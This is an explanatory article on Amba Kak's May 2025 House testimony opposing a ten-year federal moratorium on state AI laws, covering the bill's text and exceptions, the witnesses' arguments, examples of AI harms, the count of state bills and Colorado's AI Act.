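# Amba Kak's May 2025 House testimony against a moratorium on state AI laws

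## The proposed moratorium and the hearing of 21 May 2025

On 21 May 2025 Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, testified before a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee against a proposed federal ban on enforcing state laws that regulate artificial intelligence. The ban would have lasted ten years and applied to every state, county and city. Kak opposed it because Congress had passed very few AI rules, so suspending the states' rules would leave people with less protection than they already had.

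House Republicans had written the ban, which supporters and many opponents called a moratorium, into the tax and spending package that became the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Unlike an ordinary AI bill, the moratorium set no federal rules for AI and, because it was part of a budget bill, needed no Democratic votes in the Senate.

### Preemption without a federal rule

Valid federal law overrides state law on the same matter, which lawyers call preemption. When Congress preempts state law, it usually sets a national standard and decides in the same statute how far states may depart from it. A federal privacy law, for instance, might limit the personal data that companies can collect and bar states from setting different limits. People in states with stricter rules may lose some protection under such a law, but the federal limits still apply to companies.

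The moratorium would have displaced state rules without setting a federal standard. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to this in an opening statement that Kim Schrier of Washington read for him. In the official record, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), he contrasts the ban with legislation that governs AI and carries "a preemption provision that is crafted to the scope of that legislation". He also cited the House's bipartisan AI task force, which in December 2024 had advised Congress to study preemption and, if it did preempt, to be precise about definitions and scope. Hung (2026), in a law article on a Portland ordinance, makes a similar distinction between a federal statute that displaces conflicting local rules and one that "threatens to erase the space for any local voice". That phrase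 is a little strong for the moratorium, which had exceptions, but it captures what was unusual about it.

Supporters had a precedent in the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which Adam Thierer, another witness, cited. In that act, Congress barred states from imposing multiple and discriminatory taxes on the internet. That moratorium applied to certain taxes, while the 2025 text also covered rules on design, data, documentation and liability.

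### The text of the ban

The version under discussion at the hearing was section 43201 of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025), which the committee had published on 11 May. Under the moratorium in subsection (c), "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce any law or regulation" that regulates AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems.

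The moratorium's text used the word "enforce", so legislatures could still have passed AI laws during the ten years, and existing laws would have stayed on the books. But no state agency, attorney general or city could have acted on any of these laws, old or new. It is less clear whether a private lawsuit under a state AI law would have counted as enforcement by the state, though the drafters listed "civil liability" among the requirements they wanted to stop.

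The ban's scope depended on its definitions. The drafters took their definition of "artificial intelligence" from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. They defined an AI model as a software component that uses AI technology, and computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques, to turn a defined set of inputs into outputs. They defined an AI system as any software, hardware, tool or data system that runs on AI "in whole or in part", so a product with a single AI feature qualified.

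The definition of an automated decision system is the broadest. It covers any calculation derived from AI, machine learning, data analytics or "statistical modeling" that produces a simple result, such as a score, classification or recommendation, which replaces or "materially" influences a human decision. The process does not have to be new or sophisticated. The ban therefore covered a good deal of software that few people would call AI, such as a formula that ranks prospective tenants or a risk score that a benefits agency bases on past cases.

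The ten-year moratorium would have begun on the day the bill became law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had chaired the AI task force, told the hearing that "No one wants this to be 10 years" and that he would rather it last months. But the bill had no clause ending the moratorium early if Congress adopted a national AI law, so a later Congress would have had to pass legislation to end it early.

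Paragraph (2) then set out the exceptions, in four items:

- States could enforce laws whose "primary purpose and effect" was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to help its deployment or operation. A statute opening public roads to driverless cars would probably qualify.
- They could enforce laws that streamlined licensing, permitting, routing, zoning, procurement or reporting in a way that made AI easier to adopt.
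- They could enforce laws that put no substantive requirement on AI, whether in design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability, taxation or anything else. A requirement could survive if it came from federal law. It could also survive if it came from a generally applicable law, meaning one that covers conduct whatever technology people use, and fell "in the same manner" on other systems with comparable functions.
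- They could charge a fee or demand a bond only if it was reasonable, based on cost, and the same for AI as for comparable systems.

The first two items would have let a state loosen its rules for AI but not tighten them. The third was central to the argument over consumer protection. A general ban on deceptive business practices would easily have passed its test, because such a ban applies whether a company lies through a chatbot or by post. A law that singled out AI or automated decision systems would have failed if it imposed a substantive duty, so a state could not have enforced a requirement to tell job applicants that an algorithm had scored them.

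The word "and" joins the four items, so on a literal reading a law had to satisfy all of them to be exempt. A fraud statute's primary purpose is not to facilitate AI, so it would have fallen outside the exceptions, and the state would have had to argue that the statute did not regulate AI in the first place. Obernolte clearly read the items as alternatives, as the drafters probably intended. He told critics that states could keep enforcing any law that did not specifically target AI, including fraud and deceptive-practices laws. Kak had raised a related doubt a few days earlier in The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025). She said one could reasonably read an exception to cover state privacy laws, but could not count on courts to agree.

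The House changed the wording before it passed the bill on 22 May. The later version applied to laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems "entered into interstate commerce", as quoted in *Big Beautiful Bill Leaves AI Regulation to States and Localities for Now* (2025) by the law firm Proskauer. This version also exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties, according to *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, a report by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

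### The budget bill and the $500 million

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority. Axios (2025) observed after the committee's vote that the package let Republicans advance technology policies that are normally hard to pass as separate bills.

The Byrd rule lets senators object to a provision in a budget reconciliation bill if its effect on spending or revenue is merely incidental to its policy aim. A ban on enforcing state law does not, on its face, raise or spend federal money. Accounting Today's *AI regulation ban tucked into GOP tax bill* said before the committee met that the moratorium was unlikely to satisfy the rule.

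Subsection (a) of the same section, however, gave the Department of Commerce $500 million, available until 30 September 2035, to modernise and secure federal information technology with commercial AI and automation. Obernolte gave this appropriation as the reason for using the budget bill. He said that Republicans wanted to bring the productivity gains of private industry to the federal government, and that it made no sense to spend $500 million on that while state legislation "was going to interfere with the deployment of that effort". In a statement delivered by John Joyce of Pennsylvania, the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, said that if differing state laws held American AI companies back, the tools the department needed "might simply never be built", or the taxpayer would pay more for them.

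The connection between the moratorium and the Commerce Department's funding looks weak. Obernolte spoke of the federal government, but subsection (b) confines every authorised use of the money to the department. State laws generally cannot dictate how a federal department runs its computers, so they could interfere only through its suppliers, as in Guthrie's account. A state rule on hiring software seems unlikely to have much effect on the price of a new accounting system in Washington. The text also did not make the funding and the moratorium depend on each other. Commerce would have received its money whatever the states did, and states stood to lose no federal funds.

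The Markup had reported on 16 May that Republicans might argue that limits on state regulation were essential to carrying out the spending. Obernolte made that argument five days later. He may well have believed it, but it was also the argument Republicans needed under the Byrd rule.

### From the draft to the hearing

The committee's majority staff published the text on Sunday 11 May for a markup on Tuesday afternoon, according to IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*. A markup is the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. This one ran through the night. Democrats failed to remove the moratorium, and the committee approved it by 29 votes to 24 early on Wednesday 14 May, according to IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee* (2025). Two days later the House Budget Committee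 voted down the whole package, but this delayed it only briefly. By the morning of the hearing it was before the Rules Committee, where Pallone and Guthrie had both spent much of the night.

Critics objected to the speed itself. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, described the moratorium as "tucked away" in the proposal, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, told the hearing that Republicans had "snuck" it in at the last minute. The text was not secret, since it had been public for a little over two days before the committee voted, but that is very little time for a measure of this scope. Yvette Clarke of New York objected more persuasively that members should have held the discussion before the vote.

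Obernolte replied that the hearing "predates our markup last week". The hearing took place after the markup, so he evidently meant that the committee had planned it earlier. Public Citizen (2025), a consumer advocacy group, dates the public announcement of the hearing to 14 May, the day of the vote, though the planning may well have come first. No witness addressed the subcommittee on the moratorium until a week after the committee had approved it.

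The Republican majority on the Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade, chaired by Gus Bilirakis of Florida, set out three questions for the hearing in a memo of 19 May, which the R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation* quotes. The questions concerned competition with China, the European Union's AI Act, and the "patchwork", the supporters' word for state AI laws that differ from one another. The subcommittee had not billed the session as a debate on the moratorium, but members of both parties kept returning to it, and Obernolte remarked on this. Gross (2025), in *Congress begins considering first federal AI regulations*, reported that many Republicans who had earlier backed federal AI rules now wanted the moratorium first, to give Congress time to write them.

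### The four witnesses

Kak was the Democrats' witness. She co-directs the AI Now Institute, a New York research centre that studies the social effects of AI and is sharply critical of the largest technology companies. She had earlier advised the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The institute's *AI Now's Testimony on Data Minimization* (2023) records that she testified to the same subcommittee, then called Innovation, Data, and Commerce, in October 2023, at a hearing on data protection as a foundation for AI. In 2024 she argued for a federal privacy law before the Senate Commerce Committee. She warned there that without new rules AI would carry forward the invasive data practices of the previous decade, according to the institute's *AI Now Co-ED Amba Kak Testifies at Senate Hearing on AI*. Much of her 2025 House testimony grew out of that position.

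The other three witnesses came from business and from a free-market think tank:

- Sean Heather was senior vice president for international regulatory affairs and antitrust at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby, and spoke mainly about European law.
- Adam Thierer was a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, and used his opening statement to call for a moratorium.
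- Marc Bhargava was a managing director at General Catalyst, a venture capital firm with investments in AI companies, and wanted one national framework in place of separate state policies.

Kak was the only one of the four witnesses to oppose the moratorium. Partway through the morning, Obernolte described her as "very opposed", Thierer as "strongly supportive" and Bhargava as "supportive but with some caveats". He then asked Heather, who had not yet taken a position, and Heather said the Chamber would support the moratorium. The description of Bhargava's position was Obernolte's. Bhargava argued throughout for federal rules over state ones and said that a complete absence of guardrails could do real harm, but he never endorsed the ten-year ban by name.

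## Kak's argument that people would lose protection

Kak made her case in a five-minute opening statement and in answers to members, most of them Democrats. Put together, it has five steps:

1. AI systems already harm people.
2. Some of the harm is irreversible, so preventing it matters more than letting victims sue later.
3. Generally applicable laws have not prevented it.
4. Congress has passed very little that could take the place of state rules.
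5. A ban on enforcing state AI laws would therefore leave people with less protection than they have. Kak said it would "set the clock back" and "freeze it there".

The online edition of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's record omits Kak's prepared statement and written answers, so these steps come from her spoken remarks. The AI Now Institute (2025) says Kak also warned in her testimony that workers face the biggest risks. At the hearing she mentioned workers only in passing, as when she said companies use secret algorithms to "depress wages".

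No witness disputed the first step. Bhargava, the venture capitalist, conceded that there were "some horrible stories" and wanted federal regulation. The disagreement was mostly over the third and fourth steps.

### Four examples of harm

The moratorium would have left most general law in force, so an example of harm supports Kak's conclusion only if an AI-specific state law could have prevented the harm and general law could not. Kak gave four main examples, and some meet this condition better than others.

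Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, died by suicide in February 2024 after ten months of using Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. Kak said that a chatbot had "lured" him into suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged much the same in a lawsuit against the app's maker and Google. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised her complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), at a stage when it had to accept her allegations as true. According to the complaint, Setzer became addicted to the app and felt he had fallen in love with a character from *Game of Thrones*. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. In the last exchange before his death, the character allegedly urged him to "come home".

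The court filed that order on the day of the hearing and let most of Garcia's claims go forward. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the suit. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reported that the filings contained no admission of liability. The parties settled before any court decided whether the chatbot caused the death.

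A state law requiring a notice that the chatbot was not human might have done little to prevent Setzer's death, since a boy can become attached to a character he knows to be artificial. A rule keeping minors out of open-ended chats seems more likely to have helped. Until August 2024 the app was rated suitable for children of 12. In October 2025 Character.AI announced its own ban on such chats for under-18s, so the limit was at least practicable. It is less certain that a state could have imposed it. Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes about the internet, argued in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the First Amendment bars the government from requiring age checks online. States had also barely begun to legislate on chatbots when Setzer died. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, counts seven states in its *Litigation Case Study* that introduced chatbot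 bills in 2025, partly because of cases like this one. The example is therefore more relevant to laws that states were beginning to write than to laws people would have lost.

Kak's second example was a grandmother in Texas who got a phone call asking for bail money in a voice indistinguishable from her grandson's. A suspicious bank teller stepped in. Taking money this way is fraud whatever the technology, and the scammer is often hard to find. An AI-specific law would add most if it applied to someone other than the scammer, for instance by requiring companies that sell voice-cloning software to check that the voice's owner has consented. The moratorium would have blocked a civil requirement like that. But the version the House passed would still have let states enforce AI laws that carried criminal penalties, so a law making voice-cloning scams a separate crime might have survived.

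The other two examples concern systems that institutions use on people, which Kak called "far-less-shiny AI toys". She said that such systems in Arkansas reduced home care for 4,000 disabled people with serious medical conditions, and that systems in Michigan wrongly accused 40,000 people of cheating on unemployment insurance and refused them benefits. Kak cited no source for either figure at the hearing.

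Rules on state agencies' own use of AI fit the argument best. Before using an automated decision system, an agency could carry out an impact assessment, a documented check of whether the system works as claimed and whom its errors harm. A serious assessment ought to have caught software that wrongly accused 40,000 people. Lawsuits might recover lost benefits, but not the months of care a disabled person missed. Pallone noted in his opening statement that some states already had rules to make their agencies careful in buying and using AI. Under the moratorium, an agency could still have dropped a bad system voluntarily, but a law that required testing only for automated decision systems would probably have become unenforceable.

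State programmes did the harm in both cases, which slightly weakens Kak's argument. A state could also have prevented much of that harm by requiring a caseworker to confirm every accusation of fraud, whether it came from software or a neighbour's tip. The moratorium would have allowed this rule because it doesn't single out AI.

### Whether existing law is enough

Supporters of the moratorium relied heavily on rules of this general kind. In his written statement, *Adam Thierer Testimony*, Thierer listed the laws he thought already covered AI harms: bans on unfair and deceptive practices, civil rights law, product recall powers, the law on defective products, and the common law. He quoted the Massachusetts attorney general, who had advised in 2024 that the state's consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI "just as they would in any other context". Obernolte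 told critics to read the bill because he thought its exceptions protected all such laws.

Heather argued that regulators should judge products and outcomes, regardless of the technology behind them. Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, had described New Orleans police using facial recognition in ways inconsistent with a 2022 city ordinance. Heather said that this sounded like "an enforcement issue, not an AI issue", since a rule already existed. But the example works against his argument, because an ordinance restricting facial recognition is itself a local AI-specific law, and the city probably could not have enforced it under the moratorium.

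Kak had already answered the general point in an exchange with Darren Soto of Florida. If existing agencies and general rules were enough, she said, companies would not be releasing so many products that exploit children in the way Garcia's lawsuit described. She added that "prevention is the cure", since without state AI laws people would have to rely on slow, costly and complicated litigation, and some harms have no remedy at all.

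That reply shows that general law had not stopped these products, but not that AI-specific laws would have, since the products spread while states were free to pass such laws. Kak's own evidence is mixed, because she also cited two cases in which the Federal Trade Commission used existing laws that the moratorium would not have affected. One was over Amazon's long storage of children's voice recordings from Alexa, and the other was over facial recognition at the retailer Rite Aid, which had repeatedly misidentified customers. Democrats replied that the Trump administration was weakening the agency, and Yvette Clarke pointed to the administration's attempt to fire the Democratic commissioners.

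The later history of Character.AI supports both sides. Nolan reports that the company announced its ban for under-18s as lawsuits mounted and the commission investigated chatbots' effects on children. General law apparently did help to change the product, but about 20 months after Setzer died. Anyone who thinks compensation and deterrence are enough can take this as evidence that the system works. Kak's second premise is that they are not enough for some harms, and a child's death is about as clear an example as possible.

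Heather objected more broadly to prevention, saying that European regulators try to get ahead of harms that "may only be theoretical" and classify too many uses of AI as high-risk. That is a fair warning about rules based on speculation, but a weaker objection to rules aimed at harms that have already happened, which is how Kak described the rules she defended.

### Two laws for one chatbot

The exceptions are easier to judge using the example of a hypothetical company whose chatbot sometimes claims to be a person.

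Under the moratorium, a state could not have enforced a law requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Such a law does not help companies deploy AI, and it puts a requirement on AI systems that comparable systems without AI do not face. The state might have tried to make the law enforceable by extending it to every automated messaging service, including those that follow a fixed script, but a court would then have had to decide whether that made it generally applicable.

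Supporters of the moratorium gave states similar drafting advice. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, suggest that instead of passing a law on AI discrimination in loan applications, a state might strengthen its anti-discrimination rules for all automated decision systems used in lending. But the moratorium covered automated decision systems by name, so it would also have barred a requirement that applied only to them. The state would have had to cover loan officers and paper forms as well.

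In a state with no chatbot law, the attorney general might instead have sued the company for deceptive practices. A law against deception covers every business, so the suit would very probably have gone ahead unless a court had read the exceptions as requiring a law to satisfy all four. Garcia brought a similar private claim under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported that the court refused to dismiss it. Her claim rested partly on characters that insisted they were real people and partly on others with labels such as "Psychologist" and "Therapist".

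Obernolte was therefore right about the lawsuit, and Kak was right about the disclosure law. A court could have held the company liable for the chatbot's claim to be human, but the state could not have enforced a rule requiring a notice beforehand. The disclosure law also applies to a chatbot that never mentions what it is, whereas a plaintiff in a deception case must show that something misled people. Even a direct claim to be human may not be enough. Goldman objected that a character's lines are part of the app's content, not marketing, and the settlement left that argument unresolved.

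He also called the court's order "extremely dangerous" for the AI industry because it would encourage more suits, and he was unsure whether the moratorium would reduce the risk. This is a problem for the moratorium's supporters, who presented existing law as the safeguard that made state AI rules unnecessary. For a company, that safeguard can cost more and be harder to predict than a rule requiring a notice on a screen.

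Frazier and Thierer accept that the moratorium could block AI-specific additions to a general privacy law, but they deny that this would leave a legal vacuum. So both sides could agree that people would lose some rules. They disagreed about how much protection those rules added, and Kak's examples suggest that this varies a good deal from one harm to another.

### Which should come first

Many Democrats at the hearing wanted federal rules too. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for innovation, business and consumers. But these Democrats objected to blocking state laws before Congress had passed federal ones. Kathy Castor said that Republicans were "putting the cart before the horse", and Kim Schrier urged them to pass national protections first and "then deal with preemption".

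Obernolte wanted the ban first because, he said, it would send the message that "everyone needs to be motivated to come to the table". He also thought that waiting would make a federal law harder to pass. On privacy, he said, "The States got out ahead of us", and after building their own frameworks, they became the chief opponents of a federal one. He expected the same to happen with AI.

The worry about states defending their own laws is reasonable. The claim about motivation is weaker, because the ban would have put pressure mainly on people who wanted regulation. States and consumer groups would have had strong reasons to negotiate but less to bargain with. A company that disliked regulation could have had ten years without state AI rules and offered nothing in return. Trahan called the ban "another disincentive for us to act". Obernolte did have an answer for some companies, since those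 making billion-dollar investments may prefer settled federal rules to none.

Obernolte had also told the hearing that nobody wanted a ten-year moratorium. Williams and Winters (2025), in *Debunking Myths About AI Laws and the Proposed Moratorium*, replied that he should then not support a bill that imposed one. They work for the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Consumer Federation of America, which both opposed the ban. Kak went further in the AI Now Institute's interview *The GOP Bill That Would Unleash AI Is Getting Closer to Passing*, calling the ban's message "unconscionable on any timescale". Using social media as her example, she argued that regulators can hardly catch up once a harmful business model has taken hold. On that view, even a pause of months could do harm, though plainly less than a ten-year one.

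Members disagreed about why Congress had not passed a privacy law. Pallone and Trahan said that House Republican leaders had blocked the previous Congress's bipartisan bill under pressure from the largest technology companies. Bilirakis answered that Democratic leaders had blocked an earlier one. Obernolte blamed the states. All three accounts could be partly true, since congressional leaders may block a bill because states or companies object to it. None gives much reason to expect quick federal action on AI.

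Kak likewise told Clarke that the moratorium would wipe out state rules in return for a reassurance that Congress would act, and that Congress's record "does not inspire confidence". Williams and Winters note that their organisations had been asking for a comprehensive privacy law for over 25 years.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had signed two days before the hearing, was a recent counterexample. It requires platforms to remove non-consensual sexual images, including AI-generated ones, within two days of a victim's request. The House had passed it by 409 votes to 2, so Congress could evidently legislate against a narrow harm that almost nobody defends. Kak pointed out that states had acted on such fabricated images, known as deepfakes, well before Congress did.

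### What Kak asked for

Kak also wanted Congress to regulate AI, and in answer to several Democrats she proposed federal measures. She began with bright-line rules, which are flat prohibitions that an official can apply without weighing each case. She used the treatment of deepfakes as the model and wanted similar rules to take other abusive practices off the market at once. For companion chatbots, she spoke of "targeted red lines" around products that make money from children's emotional dependence, so that companies would never build them. She did not say exactly where to draw the lines, which would be the hard part of drafting such a rule. Chatbots would also have to tell people that they were talking to a bot, and remind them periodically.

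Kak called transparency the "bare minimum" and wanted it from developers as well as deployers. She said the companies that build AI systems should disclose what data they use, because otherwise a small business that deploys a system may get the blame for a harm without the information to understand or fix it. She also wanted data centres to report how much power and water they consume.

Both deployers and developers would have to back up their claims. Kak offered impact assessments as one way to find out whether a system works and what errors it makes, but said that much more was needed. Frazier and Thierer's example of a state rule that the moratorium could block would require such assessments only from companies that use AI.

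There was some common ground on disclosure. Bhargava told Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, that the government should require model cards (short documents describing a system's purpose, limits and training data) as long as the requirements were minimal and federal. Heather was warier, complaining that European rules forced companies to reveal valuable know-how to competitors. Williams and Winters answer that transparency laws almost always exempt trade secrets.

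Kak called a federal privacy law the foundation of AI regulation. Its core would be data minimization, a rule that companies may collect and keep only the personal data they need for a stated purpose. Under that rule, a company could not collect data for one service and then reuse it to train AI without asking. Kak said Amazon had defended keeping children's voice recordings by saying it needed them for AI, and she feared that any company could make the same excuse.

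She wanted the federal law to set minimum protections that states could strengthen. This would have given people everywhere a minimum they did not have in 2025, but companies would not have had the single set of rules that Bhargava wanted.

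## The dispute over differing state laws and who bears their cost

Supporters of the moratorium argued that fifty different sets of AI rules would hold companies back, especially small ones. The other three witnesses at Kak's hearing all made versions of this argument, but they wanted different things from Congress.

### Three cases for national rules

Thierer made the fullest case for the ban itself. He asked members to picture an entrepreneur in a garage trying to build an AI application while facing hundreds of definitions, compliance requirements and liability threats. He told Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, that state bills did not even agree on what counts as artificial intelligence. Differing definitions are a real problem for software companies, which often sell in every state at once, because a definition can decide whether a law covers a product. Thierer described American companies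 as squeezed between a "Brussels Effect" of European rules and a "Sacramento Effect" of state ones. He wanted a "learning period" in which the market could grow before states regulated it.

He could also cite Democratic governors. Gavin Newsom of California had vetoed a major AI bill in 2024, Ned Lamont of Connecticut worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations", and Jared Polis of Colorado had endorsed a federal moratorium. Governors seldom ask Congress to take power away from their states, so Polis's support counts for more than a complaint from industry. But Newsom's veto also shows that a governor can stop an excessive bill without Congress.

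Heather spent his opening statement on the European Union's AI Act. He said that the EU had not checked its existing laws for gaps before adding new ones, and could fine companies up to 7% of their worldwide sales. He feared that American states would do the same. He backed the moratorium by saying that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves. That may be true, but the EU prevents it by passing a common law, in this case the AI Act he had just criticised. His comparison therefore supports a national standard better than it supports a moratorium without one.

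Bhargava wanted Congress to write that standard together with industry. He cited as precedent the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which he credited with giving the internet a national framework. He complained mostly about rules that companies could not follow or officials could not administer. He said one European provision required datasets to be "free of errors", and that he had probably never seen such a dataset in over a decade in technology. Companies his firm had backed in Europe had sent auditors material on three AI models and waited more than a year without a real answer. A federal rule could have the same faults, and he asked for simple rules, including the mandatory model cards he had discussed with Laurel Lee. He also said that states were regulating partly because the federal government had not acted, which was close to the Democrats' argument.

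### The thousand state bills

Thierer, Heather, Obernolte and Guthrie all cited more than 1,000 AI bills introduced in the states. That figure is about right, since the National Conference of State Legislatures tracked 1,033 in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025). But the number of bills introduced is a poor measure of the rules companies face, because most bills fail and many that pass impose no requirements on companies.

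The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026) reports that MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation, counted 1,136 AI-related bills in 2025, of which 136 (12%) became law. Only 26 of those laws put specific requirements on private companies that develop or deploy AI, according to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025). Another 26 contained no requirements and did things like set up a task force. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* counts only bills that could affect private-sector AI, and found 210 in 42 states, of which 20 passed.

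Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, reviewed the bills in *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”*. He found that roughly 40% did not seem to be about AI, and that about 90% of the rest put no specific requirements on AI developers. He wrote that he would be surprised if more than about 40 a year mattered to companies building the most advanced models. His test is too narrow to cover the whole patchwork, since it leaves out rules for the employers and insurers that use AI. But the Consumer Federation of America (2025) cites a similar view from Dean Ball, who is on Thierer's side of the debate and worked in Trump's Office of Science and Technology Policy. Ball reportedly said that only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation. Thierer's written statement cites an article by Ball to support its sentence about the 1,000 bills.

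The patchwork was real, though. About a fifth of the nearly 700 bills from 2024 had become law, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025), and nobody at the hearing could know how many of the 2025 bills would pass. Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) reports that the number under consideration rose above 1,500 in 2026. A company can also spend more complying with one demanding law in a large state than with twenty narrow ones.

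California and Colorado, for example, both have rules on automated decisions that start on 1 January 2027, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares them in *A view from DC*. Suppose an employer uses software to score job applicants, and a manager who understands the scores reviews each file and makes the choice. California's rules would not apply, because they cover only software that substantially replaces human decision-making. Colorado's law probably would, if the score was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. Where both apply, California requires a detailed notice beforehand, while Colorado requires a short one and then a fuller explanation if the applicant is rejected. An employer can comply with both, but it needs two legal analyses and probably two sets of documents.

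### Kak's figure on deepfakes

Kak told the subcommittee that state laws were narrower than their critics suggested, and that "approximately half of all proposed legislation from the States was on deepfakes". She did not say which year she meant, and the figure does not fit the bills of 2025. About 73% of the bills that the National Conference of State Legislatures tracked that year were on subjects such as health, education, government use and private-sector use. Unless the conference filed many deepfake bills under those headings, deepfake bills cannot have made up much more than a quarter of the total.

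Her figure does match the laws that states enacted in 2025. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counts 67 new deepfake laws out of 144 AI-related laws, or 47%. Kak spoke in May, with seven months of the year left, so she cannot have been using that count. She may have been referring to an earlier year, or have said "proposals" when she meant enacted laws.

Even the corrected figure supports Kak's case against the patchwork argument, since a law against fake sexual images costs most start-ups nothing. But it also makes the moratorium look less harmful, because the version the House passed would have exempted deepfake laws that carry criminal penalties.

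On 23 May, two days after the hearing, Kak and her co-director Sarah Myers West issued a statement that used different numbers. They wrote that two-thirds of states had laws against AI-generated deepfake pornography, half had laws against deceptive AI-generated election material, and at least eleven had introduced bills on health insurers' use of AI to deny claims. They said that industry's complaint about a burdensome patchwork was "not grounded in fact". Their numbers show that many states were acting on the same few harms, but not whether the laws agreed in their details, which is what would concern a company's lawyers. The statement ends by calling these obligations "the ceiling of what we should be looking for, not the floor". Kak had told the House the reverse, so this was presumably a slip.

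Kak also called the state measures bipartisan. In a broader database that the Consumer Federation of America used, 62% of the AI bills signed into law came from states that Trump won in 2024, which supports her claim.

### Colorado's AI Act and the comparison with Europe

Heather said that AI proposals in Colorado, California, Texas and Virginia echoed Europe's approach. Kak answered that European law and the state laws "have nothing in common". Colorado is the best test of their disagreement because in 2024 it became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law.

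The act covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make or substantially influence important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a home or medical care. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The law would presume that a deployer had done so if it took a set of steps, which the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises. The deployer had to:

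- run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment;
- review each system every year for discrimination;
- tell people when the system was a substantial factor in a decision about them;
- let them correct wrong data and appeal against an adverse decision, to a human if feasible;
- publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks;
- report any discrimination it discovered to the attorney general within 90 days.

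Developers had to document their systems for deployers and disclose known risks of discrimination.

Kak told the subcommittee that Colorado's act required "baseline disclosures in high-impact settings" and impact assessments, and called this common sense. She made the act sound lighter than it was by leaving out the duty of care, the risk programme, the appeals and the reports to the attorney general. Like the European law, the act singled out high-risk uses and put duties on companies before anyone was harmed. But its main duties concerned discrimination, and companies had a defence if they followed a recognised risk framework and took steps to find and correct violations. The EU Act, as Heather described it, goes much further, especially in its fines and in the technical know-how that companies must disclose.

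The witnesses also disagreed about how much regulation had hurt Europe. Heather said that the United States had produced 40 leading AI models in 2024, compared with 15 from China and three from Europe. Thierer quoted a Wall Street Journal report that European businesses spend 40% of their IT budgets on complying with regulations. Lori Trahan thought that research funding, immigration policy and bankruptcy law explained more of the gap. Bhargava, whose firm invests on both continents, attributed the gap to many factors, including regulation and Europe's 24 official languages. The EU's AI Act can't explain much of the gap, because it came into force only in August 2024 and its main deadlines were still ahead. Older laws such as the GDPR, the EU's privacy regulation, are more plausible causes.

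The most awkward evidence for Kak came from Colorado's governor. Polis signed the act but warned that state-by-state regulation could deter innovation and that the act would create "a complex compliance regime", a phrase Evans read to the subcommittee. A year later, Polis called for a special session to fix the act. Thierer called this "buyer's remorse". Kak replied that legislators had passed the act despite an "army of Big Tech lobbyists" who called transparency too burdensome. Lobbying may explain some of the opposition, but her reply does not address Polis's point about complexity.

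Colorado's act never took effect. Legislators failed to amend it in the regular 2025 session, then held a special session in August that delayed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to a later update to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024). Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department then challenged the act in court, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026). *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, after the state Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House passed it 57 to 6.

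The replacement drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists the remaining requirements. From 1 January 2027, developers must tell deployers what a system is for, what kinds of data trained it and what its known limitations are. Deployers must tell people that they use such a system and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, explain its role. People can correct factual errors in their data and ask for human review. Until 2030, the attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix a violation, where a fix is possible, before suing. Kak's phrase "baseline disclosures" describes this law much better than the one she was defending, though it lacks the impact assessments she wanted.

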